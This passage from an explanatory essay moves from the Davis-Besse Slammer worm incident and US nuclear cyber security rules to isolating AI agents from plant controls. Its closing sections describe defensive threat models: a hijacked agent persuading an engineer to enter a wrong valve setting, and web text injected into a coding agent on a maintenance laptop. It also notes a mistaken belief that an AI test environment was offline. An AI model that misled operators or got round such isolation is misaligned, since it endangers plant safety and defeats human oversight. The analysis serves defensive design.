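The plant's network was connected to the network of its owner, FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a dedicated line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company, travelled over that line into the corporate network, and spread from there to the plant.

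The extra traffic slowed the plant's computers during the morning. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the reactor's most important readings in one place. It was out for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m. they also lost the plant process computer, which was out for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

According to the notice, the causes were the consultant's line and a missing software fix, which had been available for six months without the plant's computer engineers knowing about it. There was also no firewall between the corporate and plant networks, since FirstEnergy installed one afterwards. With that second boundary in place, one forgotten line into the company would not have given the worm an open route to the plant.

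The NRC had warned plants about this kind of connection in a February 2002 security order, which covered outside lines that bypassed their network protection. FirstEnergy's information technology staff dealt with the order but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. According to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), plant staff believed that a firewall protected the network. Anthropic and its contractor made a similar mistake 23 years later, when both believed that a test environment had no internet connection.

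Several things kept the consequences small. The worm didn't affect the systems that control and protect the reactor, so the NRC did not consider the event significant. The safety display's analogue backup kept working. The reactor had also been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its lid.

The shutdown was luck, but the other two protections came from the plant's design and would also have helped a running reactor. Its operators would still have been without two computer systems for most of an evening, and they might have found it harder to decide to take a server off the network for cleaning. The case is good evidence for keeping protection systems independent of ordinary networks, but weaker evidence about one-way links, because the notice doesn't describe the worm encountering any.

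FirstEnergy also began filtering traffic into the plant network to the same standard as traffic into the company, and required staff to document every outside connection. Other plants didn't have to do the same, because the NRC's recommendations to the country's 103 nuclear plants were not mandatory, according to CBS News.

### From a warning to a rule

The binding rule, section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), came in 2009, though the NRC had already issued confidential security orders covering computers. The rule's current text is in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. Nuclear power plants must protect the systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any supporting equipment whose failure could harm those functions. Each plant had to submit a cyber security plan for the NRC's approval.

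Several requirements address what went wrong in Ohio. Contractors must know the security rules and be trained for their duties. Staff must assess any change to a protected system before making it. Plants must have several layers of defence and be able to detect, respond to and recover from an attack.

The rule sets goals without mentioning zones or one-way links, and each plant explains in its plan how it will meet those goals. The NRC published a recommended method in Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued as *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010) and revised in 2023. Plants may use other methods if the NRC approves them.

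A public draft of the NRC's 2023 revision explains how to identify "critical digital assets", the digital equipment that a plant must protect. Staff first work out what would happen if each system failed or an attacker took it over, ignoring any safeguards already in place. The blast-radius calculation for agents takes the same worst-case approach. Critical digital assets include equipment that could provide a route to a critical system, even if that equipment does nothing important itself.

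Staff then inspect each asset and trace every cable connected to it to the far end. Where that isn't practical, they can use an electronic scan. A plant that did this in 2002 would have had a good chance of finding the consultant's line, because the safety display was connected through the plant network to the corporate one. An operator of AI agents could do the same by starting from the most dangerous instrument and tracing back to every program that can influence it. Starting from the agent's tool list is easier, but would miss routes that nobody knew the agent had.

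### Fewer controls, graded by consequence

The US rules may soon change. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its security regulations, following a 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would cut about 19% of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 to focus on safety and security rather than good general computing practice.

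Developers of new reactors could also choose a different rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which the NRC wrote for newer designs. Under eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the strength of the protection depends on whether an attack could release radioactive material above set dose limits or cause functions needed for physical security to fail. The newer rule requires "reasonable assurance" of protection, while the existing one requires "high assurance".

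It is sensible to grade protection by consequence, as the IAEA's levels also do. A small reactor that can't release much radioactive material may not need the same controls as a large one. But this approach depends on estimating the worst case correctly. If the designers overlook a way for two systems to fail together, they may give both too low a level of protection.

Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal as a whole would make plants more vulnerable to attack in order to save their owners money. NRC chairman Ho Nieh in effect replied to such objections in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026), which describes the old rules as suited to past threats and promises to remove burdens without compromising security. The criticism concerns plant security in general, so it doesn't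 settle whether the computer controls on the list are worth keeping.

Incident reports don't settle it either. According to the proposal, no plant has ever filed a report under the NRC's separate rule for cyber security events. Plants have used the general procedures for safety and security incidents instead, so the lack of separate reports doesn't mean there were no cyber security events. The NRC would now drop the separate reports.

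A change to inspections may matter more for network separation. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes an April vote to run security inspections with about half the previous resources, by assessing a plant's overall performance instead of checking separate requirements one by one. Inspectors may notice problems this way that a checklist misses, but they are less likely to find a fault like the one at Davis-Besse, which was a single undocumented line.

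The security proposal was not yet in force in late October. gHale (2026) reported then in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a separate rule on reactor licensing was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had completed under the executive order.

### Where language models sit in a plant

Neither of the two computer security rules has a separate provision for AI. Under 10 CFR 73.54, installing an agent on a protected system would change that system, so staff would have to assess the change first. Nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published more specific advice in December 2025. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure in general. Operational technology means computers that monitor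 or control physical equipment.

The agencies use the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial plant into layers:

| Layer | What it contains | AI that the agencies expect there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | A source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or process | Small predictive models that spot faults nearby |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models that warn operators of early signs of trouble |
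| 3 | Systems for supervising the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents, possibly using data exported from the plant |

The Purdue Model's layers describe what a system does, whereas the IAEA's levels describe how much protection it needs. The controller for an office air conditioner is at layer 1 of the Purdue Model but could be at level 4 or 5 in a nuclear security plan.

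Most of the AI in layers 0 to 3 is narrow. A model that predicts when a bearing will fail takes only numbers as input, so an attacker has no text in which to hide an instruction. It can still be wrong, or become less accurate as the equipment ages. Language models are usually in the office layers, where a failing agent has fewer ways to affect equipment.

CISA and the other agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before adding AI.

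The agencies prefer that systems inside the plant push data out to a model, so that the model never needs a standing connection into the plant. Data going to a business network should travel by one-way transfer through a storage area that keeps an audit record. An agent that fails on the business network can then misuse the copy it has received, but it has no open connection back into the plant.

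Equipment suppliers could undo this arrangement, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A plant that installs one could end up, like Davis-Besse, with an outside connection that its network engineers never approved. The agencies recommend asking suppliers whether the device can run without a continuous connection, and keeping control over whether its AI features are on.

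### Failing safely when a process must keep running

Earlier defences mostly fail closed, meaning they refuse a request when a check can't be completed. That works for a microscope, where a missed picture does no harm, but it can be wrong for a cooling pump, which may have to keep running or speed up while the AI system is unavailable.

CISA and its partners therefore advise plants to keep conventional automation or manual control available, and to return to it if an AI system fails or its results drop below a set standard. Staff should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. They should also test the AI away from live equipment before using it in the plant.

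The manual fallback works only if operators can still run the equipment by hand, and the agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose that skill. A plant could require operators to run the process without AI for one shift a month, and would learn fairly quickly whether they still could.

The agencies want a person in the loop where AI directly changes how equipment behaves, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend using independent sensors to check the AI's conclusions and setting limits that trigger a person's involvement. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from users and ordinary machines, so investigators can tell which one acted.

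### Advice, analysis and control

Public plans for AI in nuclear energy, such as those of the Prometheus collaboration, cover very different kinds of work. An agent can draft a licensing document without any connection to a reactor, but it needs an inbound connection to adjust a pump.

| Use of AI | Connection it needs | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting design or licensing documents | None to the plant | Put an error in front of a reviewer |
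| Predicting maintenance | A one-way copy of sensor readings | Lead staff to replace a part too early or too late |
| Recommending a setting | A one-way copy, plus an operator who decides | Persuade the operator to make a bad change |
| Changing a setting | A way into the control network | Affect equipment before anyone notices |

In the agencies' worked example, which is on the second row, a fictional company wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead and reduce its downtime by a quarter. The main risk the agencies name is that staff replace equipment too soon, which would waste money. But a well-designed one-way link would prevent the AI from damaging the generator directly.

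Research reactors and radiochemistry laboratories, which study radioactive substances, can make the same distinction between analysis and control. An agent that identifies the substances in a sample from exported measurements is doing analysis, while one that opens a valve in the sample's shielded chamber is exercising control. 10 CFR 73.54 applies to nuclear power plants, so it wouldn't cover a university's radiochemistry laboratory. The IAEA's method could still help, because it matches protection to consequences. Most such laboratories could cause less harm than a power reactor, so they wouldn't need level 1 protection throughout.

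An agent's use can also move down the table without anyone deciding that it should. The agent may begin by recommending settings. After a few months of good advice, staff may write a small program that enters its recommendations automatically. That program needs a way into the control network, so the plant should assess it as a new control system, even though the agent hasn't changed.

### When an experiment needs an answer

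Strict separation suits a power plant because the plant should do roughly the same thing every day, but researchers often need to change an experiment after each result. Suppose an experiment has 40 ten-minute measurements, and an agent uses each result to choose the next temperature. If changing the temperature took almost no time, the measurements would take about 6 hours and 40 minutes with a direct connection.

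If the agent sits behind a one-way link, a person has to read each recommendation, check it and enter it by hand. At 20 minutes per change, the same experiment takes 20 hours. If staff enter changes only once a day, it takes 40 days.

Batching the recommendations recovers much of the lost time. If the agent recommends eight temperatures at a time, staff do five reviews, and the experiment takes a little over eight hours. But the agent can't use a surprising result until the batch is finished, so some measurements may turn out to be useless.

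Isolation also hinders work that doesn't control any equipment. Current US rules require companies to keep certain sensitive security information on standalone computers. The NRC calls this a significant burden, particularly for companies designing security into new reactors, and proposes letting people view the information over a network under strict controls. The regulator is thus acknowledging that the drawbacks of complete isolation can outweigh its benefits, at least for some information.

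Zones are a better solution for many experiments. The equipment that heats a sample beside a research reactor, for example, can be in a separate zone from the reactor's controls. An agent could run inside the experiment's zone and adjust the heater directly, within limits set in hardware, while the reactor's systems accept no input from that zone. If the agent failed, it could ruin the sample but not change the reactor's power.

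This works only when the experiment and the reactor are independent. A test that deliberately changes the reactor's operating conditions needs a way to influence it. A gateway that allows limited writes, like the one proposed for the Advanced Photon Source, would be faster than going through an operator, but it would give up the hardware guarantee. For changes that could affect nuclear safety, using an operator is probably worth the delay.

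### What files and people carry across

A network with no outside connection still needs software updates, new settings and repairs. The IAEA notes that isolated zones always depend at some point on information from elsewhere, for example on a disc or USB stick, and that attackers could exploit each delivery. The NRC's draft guide uses the term "sneaker nets" for people carrying data between machines by hand, and tells plants to protect standalone systems as carefully as connected ones.

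An agent can affect equipment behind a one-way link through people, even when they carry no files across. Suppose an office agent studies exported readings and recommends opening a valve to 40%, when the correct figure is 30%. An engineer reads the recommendation, walks to the control room and enters 40. The link worked as designed. It removed the direct arrow from the agent to the valve in the map used to calculate blast radius, but an indirect path still runs through the engineer.

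The engineer may notice the mistake, which is the main advantage of this route over a direct connection. But the IAEA warns that attackers can trick engineers, guards and contractors into helping them. A hijacked agent could give a convincing reason for the change. Most testers in the coding study missed a plainly dangerous command, and a valve setting that is off by ten points is much harder to spot.

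A plant can narrow this route by giving the agent a form that accepts only the name of a valve and a number, which would keep persuasive explanations and hidden instructions out of the control room. Someone who hasn't read the agent's reasoning could compare the number with readings from the plant's own instruments. The control system should then apply its usual limits, whoever enters the value.

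Banning files altogether would also block updates, leaving an isolated system to accumulate unpatched flaws like the one at Davis-Besse, where engineers had not installed a fix that had been available for six months. Staff could instead check each update on a separate machine, confirm that it comes from the supplier and try it on test equipment before carrying it inside.

Maintenance laptops need particular care because engineers use them to program controllers and then take them elsewhere. The NRC's draft guide lets plants either treat such a laptop as a critical digital asset or control it as a portable device. Neither the rule nor a one-way link would stop an engineer from asking a coding agent on that laptop to write a controller's next program. If the laptop had been online earlier that day, text from a web page could influence code inside the strictest zone. A plant that wants help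 from a coding agent should run it on a different computer and have someone review and test the program before it reaches the laptop.
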